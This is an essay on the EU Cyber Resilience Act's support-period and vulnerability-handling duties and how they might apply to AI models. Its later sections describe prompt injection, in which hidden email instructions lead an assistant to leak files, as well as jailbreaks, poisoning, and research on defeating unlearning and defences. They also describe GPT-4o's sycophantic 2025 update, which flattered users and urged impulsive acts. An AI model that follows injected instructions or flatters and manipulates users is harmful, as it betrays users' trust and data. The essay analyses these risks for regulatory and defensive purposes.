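# EU Cyber Resilience Act Support Periods as a Model for Maintaining Deployed AI Models

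## What does the Cyber Resilience Act require during a support period?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), regulates the security of software and connected devices. It applies to "products with digital elements", a term that covers hardware, software and any remote processing a product needs to work. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes the product or has it made, and markets it under their own name. During the support period, which lasts for some years after release, the manufacturer must keep dealing with the product's vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

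Companies that develop AI models face similar questions about how long they should keep correcting a model after its release and what they owe the people who depend on it when they withdraw it. The Act is a possible template for answering them, although whether it already covers AI models is a separate and complicated question.

The Act's first recital (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles) describes two problems. Products are insecure, with widespread vulnerabilities and patchy security updates, and users know too little to choose secure products or use them safely. The support rules address both problems by requiring manufacturers to keep fixing vulnerabilities and to tell buyers when the fixes will end.

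The Act has been in force since December 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers therefore don't yet have to provide a support period under the Act, and there is no track record for judging the requirement.

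That announcement, dated 27 July 2026, accompanied the Commission's final guidance on interpreting the Act. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, says the guidance cannot be formally adopted until all the translations are ready. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, will probably follow the guidance anyway.

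### Setting the period

Article 13(8) requires the manufacturer to choose a support period that reflects how long the product is expected to be in use. The manufacturer must consider users' reasonable expectations, the nature of the product (including its intended purpose), and any EU law that fixes a lifetime for products of that kind.

It may also look at some other things:

- the support periods that competitors give similar products
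- whether the environment the product runs in will still be available
- the support periods of bought-in components that provide core functions
- guidance from the Commission and from ADCO, the group in which the national authorities coordinate

The manufacturer must weigh these factors proportionately and record the information it relied on in the product's technical documentation, which authorities can ask to see.

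The item about competitors can lead to circular reasoning. If every maker of video doorbells looks at what the others offer, each can use the others' short support periods to justify its own. To counter this, the Act requires ADCO to publish average support periods by product category and allows the Commission to set a minimum for a category where market data suggests that manufacturers are choosing inadequate periods.

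Five years is the minimum, except for a product that people will probably use for a shorter time, whose support period equals its expected use time. Recital 60 gives examples of products with longer and shorter use times. Routers, operating systems and video-editing tools often stay in use for more than five years and should get longer support, and industrial control systems longer still. A contact-tracing app for a pandemic might need support only while the pandemic lasts. Some subscription software stops working when the subscription expires, so its use ends then.

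The *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which European Commission staff wrote and which do not represent the Commission's official position, explain that a product expected to be used for less than five years must be supported for exactly that time, regardless of the other criteria. If the expected use is longer than five years, the manufacturer weighs all the criteria and need not match the support period to the expected use time. A router that people will keep for nine years must therefore get at least five years of support and may well need more, but not necessarily nine.

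### How five years became a minimum

The five-year figure seems to have begun as a maximum. *A support period covering the entire expected product lifetime*, an undated discussion paper from the Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium, Austria, Italy and Finland, describes the Commission's original 2022 proposal as having a "5 year maximum". The six governments objected that users should be able to rely on industrial control systems for at least ten or twenty years, and that a cap would give manufacturers a reason to stop support at five. Users would then either keep using an insecure product, unknowingly or because they could not replace it, or throw away one that still worked.

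They wanted support to cover a product's whole expected lifetime, and the law to tie that lifetime to users' reasonable expectations, to avoid a "race to the bottom" among manufacturers. They also asked for an end date given as a month and year, and for published statistics on the lifetimes manufacturers declare.

The adopted Act changed five years from the maximum support period to the minimum, and it includes versions of both transparency measures. On the main point, the governments got less than they asked for. They had warned that a phrase like "appropriate to the expected lifetime" would give manufacturers too much freedom to choose a shorter period for economic reasons. The final text uses "reflects", which is not obviously stricter, and the FAQ reading above shows that manufacturers still have some of that freedom.

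### Handling vulnerabilities

Part II of Annex I lists what a manufacturer must do during the support period. It must keep a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the product's components. It must also test the product's security regularly. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm summary, the final guidance expects manufacturers to check whether new threats call for new tests, rather than only repeat the same test on a schedule. The manufacturer must also give outsiders a contact address for reporting flaws and have a policy for handling those reports before they become public.

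When a vulnerability is found, the manufacturer must address it "without delay", in relation to the risk it poses. Security updates, which remove or reduce a vulnerability, must reach users securely, free of charge and with advice on what to do. A business customer with a tailor-made product can agree to other terms on price. Once an update is out, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability and its severity, though it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

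None of this means that every vulnerability needs a patch. The European Commission's staff give three cases:

- A smart home hub has a flaw that lets remote attackers run their own code on it and take control of other devices. The manufacturer may have to issue an immediate patch along with guidance for users.
- A Wi-Fi router contains a faulty software library, but the router's code never calls the faulty functions. Here the manufacturer may only need to document the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release.
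- An office printer has a debugging interface that someone left enabled. To exploit it an attacker would have to break a seal, take the printer apart and solder wires to the motherboard, so a note in the documentation and some advice to users may do.

If a manufacturer cannot fix a grave vulnerability and so cannot bring the product back into line with the security requirements, Article 13(21) requires it to withdraw the product from sale or recall it from users, as appropriate. According to the FAQs, this should be rare and arise mainly with hardware.

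The duty also covers third-party components. If a component's own support ends before the product's and a vulnerability then appears in the component, the product's manufacturer must still deal with it by finding a workaround, replacing the component or writing a patch itself. The manufacturer does not have to make users install updates. For consumer products, automatic updates should normally be on by default, but users can switch them off, and the manufacturer is not responsible if they do.

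### Updates, versions and substantial modifications

Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features, so that users can get a fix without having to accept unrelated changes. The FAQs describe an exception in which a PDF reader's vulnerable file parser needs replacing with a stricter one that rejects some files the old one opened. A combined update is acceptable in that case because the change in function is part of the fix.

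Article 13(9) requires manufacturers to keep each security update they issue during the support period available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. This helps people who reinstall an old program or start using an old device again. The requirement does not oblige manufacturers to write new updates.

The Cyber Resilience Act treats a substantially modified product as a new product, so the manufacturer must assess its conformity again, though it can reuse tests and documents for the parts that did not change. A modification is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it alters the product's intended purpose or raises its cybersecurity risk. A new feature that gives attackers another way in may well qualify, but an ordinary security fix or a new interface language does not.

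According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, even a security update can count as a substantial modification if it alters data flows or adds externally reachable interfaces in ways the risk assessment did not foresee. The Commission's March 2026 draft, *CRA draft guidance*, gave the example of a program that encrypts files on the user's own computer until a security fix makes it send every file to the manufacturer's servers instead.

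Under the draft guidance, each substantially modified version of a product needed a newly declared support period. The final guidance instead calls for the manufacturer to reassess the period against the criteria in Article 13(8), and both Orrick and Addleshaw Goddard report that this does not automatically reset or extend it. Industry had also lobbied over a related concern, that every bug fix might start another five-year period. The Cybersecurity Coalition describes this concern in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* and welcomes the clarification that minor updates do not start a new period.

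Article 13(10) also lets a manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions of a software product fix vulnerabilities only in the latest one, provided that users of the older versions can upgrade for free and without spending more on the hardware or software they use with it. The manufacturer would not meet this condition if users had to buy a faster processor to run the new version. It must still maintain its other vulnerability-handling processes, such as its disclosure policy, for all of those versions.

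### When support ends

Buyers must be able to see the end date of support, including at least the month and year, at the time of purchase. When that date arrives, the product should display a notice if technically feasible. Shops can lawfully keep selling old stock after that, so a customer may buy a device that no longer has support, with the printed date as their main protection.

Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the final guidance, manufacturers' reporting duties outlast the support period. The manufacturer of an unsupported product may therefore have to warn people about an attack without having to fix the vulnerability. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available,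 according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

For the repair work itself, recital 61 only suggests that manufacturers consider releasing the source code, either to the public or to another company that commits to continuing the vulnerability handling. If they release it to a company, they can use a contract to keep the code confidential. A recital creates no duty, so a manufacturer that decides against releasing the code breaks no rule. Article 13(11) also allows manufacturers to keep public archives of old versions, as long as they clearly warn users about the risks of unsupported software.

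A company that shuts down, and so can no longer comply, must tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users (Article 13(23)). The article does not require the company to find anyone to take over.

### An example with dates

Suppose a company first supplies an accounting program in the EU in March 2028 and expects customers to use it for seven years. The five-year minimum support period would end in March 2033. After weighing the criteria, the company decides to support the program for all seven years and shows "March 2035" as the end date at the point of sale.

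The support period starts with that first supply. Later downloads of the same version are not new placements on the market, as Orrick explains, so a customer who buys that version in March 2032 gets three years of support. For hardware, each unit counts separately. If the company also made card readers, a batch produced and first supplied in 2030 would need its own support period, even if the readers were identical to those of 2028.

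In March 2031 the company releases a version that can make payments from customers' bank accounts. The company did not foresee this change in its original risk assessment, and it raises the cybersecurity risk, so it is a substantial modification. The company carries out a new conformity assessment for what has changed. Because the new version is free and runs on the same computers, the company can stop fixing the 2028 version and point its users to the new one. If the new version had required new computers, the company would have had to keep fixing the 2028 version until March 2035.

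The company must also reassess the end date. Under the March draft, the 2031 version would have needed its own support period, running to at least March 2036 unless its expected use time was shorter. Under the final guidance, the company can keep the March 2035 date if the criteria still support it. They clearly do if the company expects customers to have stopped using the 2031 version by then, because its expected use time is then four years and the exception for short-lived products applies. The case is harder if customers will clearly use the new version until 2038. One could argue that four more years are enough because the program as a whole has had its five years, counting from 2028, or that they are too few because the law treats the 2031 version as a new product with seven years of expected use. The second argument looks closer to the wording of Article 13(8), but no court will have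 reason to rule on the question before the main duties apply.

Suppose the company keeps March 2035 as the end of its support period. In March 2034 it issues a security update for the 2031 version. Only a year of support remains, so the ten-year rule applies, and the update must stay available until March 2044, nine years after support ends. If the company learns in 2037 that attackers are exploiting a different flaw, it must send the early warning within 24 hours and tell the affected customers, but it does not have to write a patch.

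## Do AI models already fall under such duties?

Some do, depending mostly on how the model reaches its users. The Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers models built into a product, such as a phone or an installed program. It leaves out most hosted models, which people use over the internet and which run on the computers of their provider (the company that developed and released the model) or of a cloud company. It is harder to determine whether the Act covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the provider has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

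The Act's text does little to answer this question. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) found that the Act mentions artificial intelligence only to cross-refer to the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI, and never uses the term "machine learning". The European Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws fit together, but Orrick reports that the final guidance of July 2026 defers this question.

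### Hosted models

The Act covers software that people obtain and run on their own systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the final guidance, software that users only access remotely is not a product with digital elements. The Act therefore generally does not cover a chatbot that people open in a web browser, or a model that developers reach through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

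The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer developed the software or had it made to order. Suppose a provider also offers its chatbot as a phone app. The app is a product, it cannot answer anything without the model, and the same company made both. On a plain reading, the model is then part of the app, and the provider must handle the model's vulnerabilities for as long as it supports the app. Someone who uses the same model on the same servers through a browser does not get the Act's protection. This result is odd, but it follows from writing the law around products.

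The European Commission's March 2026 draft guidance includes an example close to AI. An industrial robot sends camera images to a cloud service that its manufacturer developed, and the service locates a part and tells the robot how to pick it up. Under the draft, the service counts as part of the robot, even though it runs on rented servers.

Many companies instead build their apps on someone else's hosted model. The draft's nearest example is a bank that puts another firm's customer support chat into its app. The chat is not the bank's own remote processing, because the bank neither developed nor commissioned it. That would still be true if the bank licensed a slightly modified version of a standard service. The bank must treat the chat like a bought-in component, which means assessing the risks, limiting what the chat can reach inside the app and checking the supplier's security. The draft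 also suggests that the bank use the contract to get assurances about vulnerability handling.

According to the same draft, a major change to the supplier's service is not a substantial modification of the bank's app, although the bank may have to revise its risk assessment or even find another supplier. This matters for AI because a provider can replace the model behind an API at any time. The law firm CMS warns that such an update can change a product's security assumptions overnight.

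For cloud services themselves, recital 12 refers to the NIS2 Directive, the EU's law on the security of important organisations. NIS2 covers software, platforms and computing infrastructure supplied as cloud services by medium-sized or larger companies, which would probably include most big providers of hosted models. It requires a company to manage the risks to its networks and systems and to report significant incidents, but not to maintain any particular service for any length of time.

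### Open-weight models

It is unclear whether weights are software. Article 3 defines software as the part of a system that consists of "computer code". The draft guidance says this generally means machine code or source code, both of which it describes as instructions for a computer. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, a law firm's summary, likewise refers to code that enables someone to give orders to a computer. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads and calculates with, so a file containing only weights looks more like data than code.

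On the other hand, providers often publish weights together with code for running them, and that code is plainly software. Some model files can also carry executable code. CMS cites security researchers who found around 100 models on a large public repository that ran malicious code when loaded. A court might also reason from the Act's purpose that weights serve the same function as written instructions in an ordinary program. Neither the Act nor the Commission's draft settles the matter, but the literal reading seems stronger for bare weights, and the broader one for a package that is ready to run.

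If the release does count as software, its licence matters, because the Act has lighter rules for free and open-source software. To qualify under Article 3(48), a release must have openly shared source code and a licence that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the software. The draft guidance confirms that a release must meet both conditions.

Some open-weight models have standard licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that grant all these rights. Meta's Llama licences don't, because they prohibit certain uses and require very large companies to ask for separate permission.

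The source code condition is harder to apply. If a model's "source" is the code and data used to train it, few open-weight models qualify, because providers usually keep the training data private. If the source is the weights, every model with a permissive licence qualifies. The draft guidance gives some indirect support to the second view. It explains that people need source code because they cannot practically modify software without it. People can modify a model with only its weights.

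The Act applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Recital 18 makes an exception for free and open-source software that the manufacturer does not monetise. A company that gives away a model under a restrictive licence can't rely on that exception, so it may have all of a manufacturer's duties, including the support period, even if the model brings in no money. The same company might have very few duties if it released the model under the Apache licence.

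The meaning of "monetising" is also uncertain. Under the draft guidance, a free VPN app is on the market if users can pay for extra servers through it, but a free tool whose publisher separately sells optional training is not. The guidance treats the free and paid editions of a program as two products, and only the paid one is on the market. Many providers publish a model's weights and also sell hosted access to it. The rule for editions suggests that the free weights stay off the market. But recital 15 treats "an intention to monetise" as a sign of commercial activity, and a regulator could argue that the free weights exist to bring customers to the paid service.

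inno3's *Open source and AI* lists indirect remuneration and integration into a commercial service among the grey areas. It also notes that the AI Act's exemptions for open source start from the licence and publication, rather than from commercial activity. The same release could therefore get lighter treatment under one law and not the other.

A company whose free release doesn't count as placed on the market may still be an "open-source software steward", the Act's term for an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, and those that help with development must report actively exploited vulnerabilities. Stewards don't have to set a support period, and the Act exempts them from fines.

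A company that uploads a model's weights and provides no further support may not even be a steward, because the definition requires sustained support. The provider that does least after release would then have the fewest duties. The repository that hosts the files doesn't take on those duties either, because under recital 20 hosting alone does not make a product available on the market.

### Models built into products

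A company that builds a model into its product and sells the product under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. Recital 34 applies the vulnerability-handling duties to products "in their entirety", including every integrated component, so the legal status of the model's weights matters much less here. If a weakness in a phone's built-in model lets an attacker take control of the phone, the phone itself has a vulnerability.

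Suppose a manufacturer sells a smart door lock in 2028 that uses an open-weight model to recognise faces, and promises support until 2034. The model's provider stops maintaining it in 2030. In 2032, a researcher shows that wearing glasses with a printed pattern makes the lock accept a stranger as a resident. The lock's manufacturer must still deal with the problem, perhaps by replacing the model, adding a second check or switching face recognition off. Normally it would also have to report the flaw to whoever maintains the model, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty doesn't apply when a component has no maintainer.

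The manufacturer must exercise due diligence before choosing a component. Recital 34 suggests looking for a CE marking (the sign that a product meets EU rules), checking whether the component gets regular security updates, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests. Open-weight models often have no CE marking and no record of security updates, so manufacturers that use them will have to rely heavily on the tests. CMS reports that one repository's scanning partner had recorded around 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings across the repository's models, and that attackers can evade the scanners with an unusual compression format.

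### Fine-tuning

Companies often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. The law firm CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" that a company has substantially modified an existing product and so has become a manufacturer itself. That is one firm's reading, and it seems too broad as a general rule, because the test is still whether the product's purpose or risk has changed in an unforeseen way. Fine-tuning a chatbot to run commands on the user's computer probably changes both, but fine-tuning a translation model on legal vocabulary may change neither.

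According to Addleshaw Goddard, a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name is the manufacturer of that product, even if it adapted some of the components. Fine-tuning therefore changes a company's legal position mainly when the company takes a product already on the market, alters the model inside and supplies the result to others. If the change does not affect the security of the whole product, the company's duties extend only to the part it modified. It may struggle to rely on that limit, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in areas that the new examples did not cover.

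Under the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that, so a small company could become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act by fine-tuning a model for an afternoon, without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

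### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Some also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of that act, a high-risk system that meets the act's security and vulnerability-handling requirements is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The presumption does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

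The company normally follows the AI Act's procedure to show that it complies with both laws. The exception is a product that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical and that the AI Act would let the company assess itself. In that case, the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedures apply to the cybersecurity part, so that the overlap doesn't lower the level of scrutiny.

Recital 51 adds that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider attempts by outsiders to alter the system's "use, behaviour or performance". It names data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, and adversarial attacks, in which an attacker crafts an input to cause the model to make a mistake, like the glasses in the door lock example. The recital covers only high-risk systems and creates no duty of its own. But it shows that legislators regarded these attacks as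 cybersecurity risks, and it would be strange if the same attack did not count as one against a product that was not high-risk. The recital does not mention prompt injection, in which text that a model processes contains hidden instructions from an attacker. Mayoral-Vilches calls its place in the Act "a real question" and does not answer it.

Article 12 only helps where both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act apply. Both cover recruitment software that an employer installs on its own computers. If the employer uses the same software through a browser, usually only the AI Act applies, and there is no support period.

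### What other EU law requires after release

None of the EU's other main laws on AI and defective products sets a minimum number of years for maintaining a model, though several come close in other ways.

The AI Act regulates models and the systems built on them separately. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an AI agent built on another company's general-purpose model involves two regulated objects and possibly two responsible companies. Article 72 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. If a system no longer meets the law's requirements, the company must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

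Article 13 of the AI Act contains the closest thing to a support period. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its expected lifetime and any maintenance it needs, including software updates. But the company chooses the lifetime, and the AI Act has no counterpart to the Cyber Resilience Act's five-year minimum or its criteria for setting a support period.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law adopted that year moved the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The December 2027 date is nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where certain product safety laws already give equivalent protection.

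The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

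The security duty for these models is narrower than vulnerability handling. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes protecting a model from theft or copying, the focus at the model level, from making a deployed system resist manipulation, the focus of Article 15. A provider could guard its weights perfectly and still leave a flaw that affects its users unfixed. The duty to reduce systemic risks might require a repair if the flaw could cause large-scale harm, but it would not cover most ordinary bugs.

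The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet these duties. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting the models it covers until they publish the weights or securely delete them. This commitment can last well beyond a model's retirement, when the provider stops offering access to it. It protects the public from the harm a stolen model could do, but doesn't help customers who still depend on a model after its retirement.

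Under the revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must pay compensation when a defective product injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data, even without proof of fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software however the supplier delivers it, so a hosted model that is outside the Cyber Resilience Act can still give rise to a claim. According to recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a lack of security updates can trigger this liability. The manufacturer is not liable if it had no control over the missing update, for example because the user didn't install it.

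The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but it gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep fixing dangerous flaws for about ten years after a product reaches the market, when claims generally expire. The incentive is weak where a failure only costs a business money, because companies cannot claim under the directive and pure financial loss does not count as damage. Open-weight models may fall outside the directive. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the Commission's draft guidance notes that the directive treats bare source code as information rather than as a product. A provider could try to argue that bare weights are also information.

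## Can a flaw in an AI model be patched like a software vulnerability?

It often can't. Programmers can repair the ordinary software around a model in the usual way. But when the flaw is a behaviour the model has learned, the provider can usually make it rarer but can't reliably check that it is gone.

### What changes when the flaw is in the weights

The European Commission's FAQs mention a smart home device that doesn't properly check the certificates proving a server's identity, so an attacker can intercept its traffic. To fix a flaw like this, a programmer reproduces the attack, finds the faulty routine and rewrites it. She then tests whether the change broke anything else, and the manufacturer ships the update. The original attack then fails every time, and the programmer can explain why.

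Suppose instead that a model sometimes gives a dangerously wrong dose for a common medicine. Even reproducing the fault is hard, because the same question may get a different answer each time. Shelby (2026) notes in *The AI Resilience Gap* that this hinders both testing and the investigation of incidents. The provider has to ask the question many times and measure how often the answer is wrong.

A model's wrong answer also can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The model computes the answer from billions of weights, which also help produce its other answers. The provider therefore usually trains the model further and checks whether the error rate has fallen, and rarely corrects the weights by hand.

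Testing for side effects is also harder. Tests of both software and models cover only a sample of what users might do, and flaws in either can be intermittent. But a programmer can often work out from the code how software will treat inputs she hasn't tried, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a large model.

### Bugs, attacks and bad behaviour

If a caching error in a chatbot app shows one customer another customer's conversations, the flaw is in ordinary code and an ordinary software patch can fix it. The Act's vulnerability-handling duties fit such bugs without adjustment.

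Prompt injection depends on both the model and how it is integrated into a product. For example, an assistant might read an email containing hidden instructions, follow them and send private files to a stranger. CMS's *AI in every product* states that the vulnerability in products that use commercial models typically arises in the integration rather than within the model, which is only partly true here. The company that connected the assistant to the files made the theft possible, but the attack works because the model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from text it was only supposed to read.

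Article 3(40) of the Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". The Act calls a vulnerability exploitable if an adversary could use it in practice. On a plain reading, the flaw behind the email attack meets both definitions.

Jailbreaks, in which users prompt a model to give help it should refuse, fit the Act less well. Under Article 3(42), a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Jailbreaking a hosted model misuses the provider's system, but a person who jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer owns the system, so the duty to report active exploitation would not apply in that case.

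When a patient asks a model an honest question and gets the wrong medicine dose, there is no attacker, and the patient has not exploited a weakness. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harmful events and circumstances as well as deliberate actions, but something must still exploit the weakness. The Cyber Resilience Act's repair duty therefore leaves out much of what people worry about in AI models.

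### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One such fault reached the public through an update meant to improve the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a chatbot that about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

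The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it said only that each "may have played a part". A software company with a similar problem could usually remove the changes one at a time until the fault disappeared, but here each removal would require another round of training and testing.

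Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when other measurements look good.

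Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the company's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The comparison is apt, but an outage is obvious at once, whereas the company spent two days watching early use and feedback before it was sure something was wrong.

### Retraining, unlearning and editing

The most direct remedy is to train the model further, on examples of the behaviour the provider wants or with rewards for better answers. Anyone who has the weights can do this, but customers of a hosted model can do it only if the provider offers fine-tuning.

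Retraining can fix a model with little data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in models that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly malicious. A small amount of data can also make a model worse. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes, gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. A provider that retrains a model to fix one flaw therefore has to retest behaviour that seems unrelated.

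Unlearning is training that aims to remove a particular ability, such as answering questions about biological weapons, but it seems to hide the ability more than delete it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested leading unlearning methods against eleven kinds of attack, some of which altered the model itself. Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps, which is very little work for anyone who has the weights.

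Leaving the knowledge out from the start lasts longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities, though they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. However, a provider can't patch a released model this way and has to train a new one.

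Editing is in principle more precise, because the editor finds the weights that matter most for a single fact and alters only those. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods with reported success rates of around 96% succeeded only 38.5% of the time under conditions closer to real use. The earlier tests had given the model parts of the correct answer while it was responding.

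### Filters, instructions and permissions

Other remedies, such as filters, leave the weights unchanged. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The provider of a hosted model can add one, as can a company that builds the model into its own product.

The best defences have performed well. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) had people attack a filtered prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours. Nobody found one technique that got it to answer most of the forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unfiltered model, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals in real use by only 0.38 percentage points but needed 23.7% more computing power. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues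 (2026) reported a successor that used much less computing power and refused 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic ran both studies and was testing its own defences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters, special training and protective prompts. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A low attack success rate against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a fix will last.

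Changing a model's standing instructions is the quickest remedy, and any company that builds on the model can usually do it, but the model may not follow the new instructions. OpenAI tried this first in response to the sycophantic update, late on the Sunday after release. OpenAI says the change quickly reduced much of the harm, but it gave no figures and began withdrawing the update the next day.

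Limiting an assistant's permissions is more reliable. If an assistant has no means of sending email, no hidden instruction can make it send any. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans its actions from the user's request alone and restricts where data from untrusted text can go. With provable security, it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The model is still as easy to mislead, but ordinary code limits the damage. Of these remedies, limiting permissions is the closest to a conventional security patch, and the companies that connect models to email and files are often in the best position to apply it.

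### Going back to an older model

A provider can also replace the faulty model. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. If the older model never had the fault, replacement removes it more reliably than the other remedies. But replacement also removes whatever the update improved, and it doesn't help when every version has the flaw, as is usually the case with prompt injection.

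OpenAI still planned to change its training and instructions and add more guardrails, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode.

### Can a security fix leave everything else alone?

A provider can add filters and permissions without changing the model, so they can meet the Act's rule that security updates should come separately from new features. Retraining generally can't meet it, because the new weights replace the old ones as a whole. A customer can't install the part that resists prompt injection while keeping the old writing style.

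The PDF reader falls under the exception because its safer file parser rejects some files that the old one opened. The European Commission also gives the example of a product with several interfaces, where the security update consists of switching off the vulnerable one. A provider could argue that a retrained model is like the new parser, since making a model more cautious about instructions in documents is bound to change how it handles documents.

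The argument works up to a point. The PDF reader's manufacturer knows what the new parser checks and can warn customers which files will stop opening, but a provider can't list everything that will stop working in a retrained model. It can publish test results for the old and new versions, and a sensible version of the rule for AI would require this whenever the provider can't separate the fix from other changes. The rule would also require a filter or a permission instead of retraining where either would be enough.

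Whether a retrained model would count as a substantial modification depends partly on what the manufacturer anticipated in its first risk assessment. The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* gives the example of a manufacturer that expects some encryption methods to become obsolete and assesses the replacements in advance, so switching to one later is not a substantial modification. It shouldn't be enough for an AI provider to write "regular retraining" into its first risk assessment, because the provider would not have assessed the retrained model, whereas the encryption manufacturer had assessed the actual replacement.

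### How fixes reach users

The provider of a hosted model can easily deliver a fix by changing the model on its own computers. Everyone who uses that version gets the fix without installing anything, so users who ignore updates are no longer a problem.

Users of hosted models also lose the ability to refuse updates. The Act lets users postpone or switch off automatic updates, but someone using a hosted model may not know that it has changed. OpenAI did not announce the April GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Shelby describes one possible result, "silent degradation", in which a business's system keeps answering on time and in the right format after a provider changes the model, but the answers get worse. Monitoring that only checks whether the service is running won't detect this. Shelby argues this from principle and doesn't measure how often it happens,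 but the GPT-4o update shows that a provider can miss such a change in its own tests.

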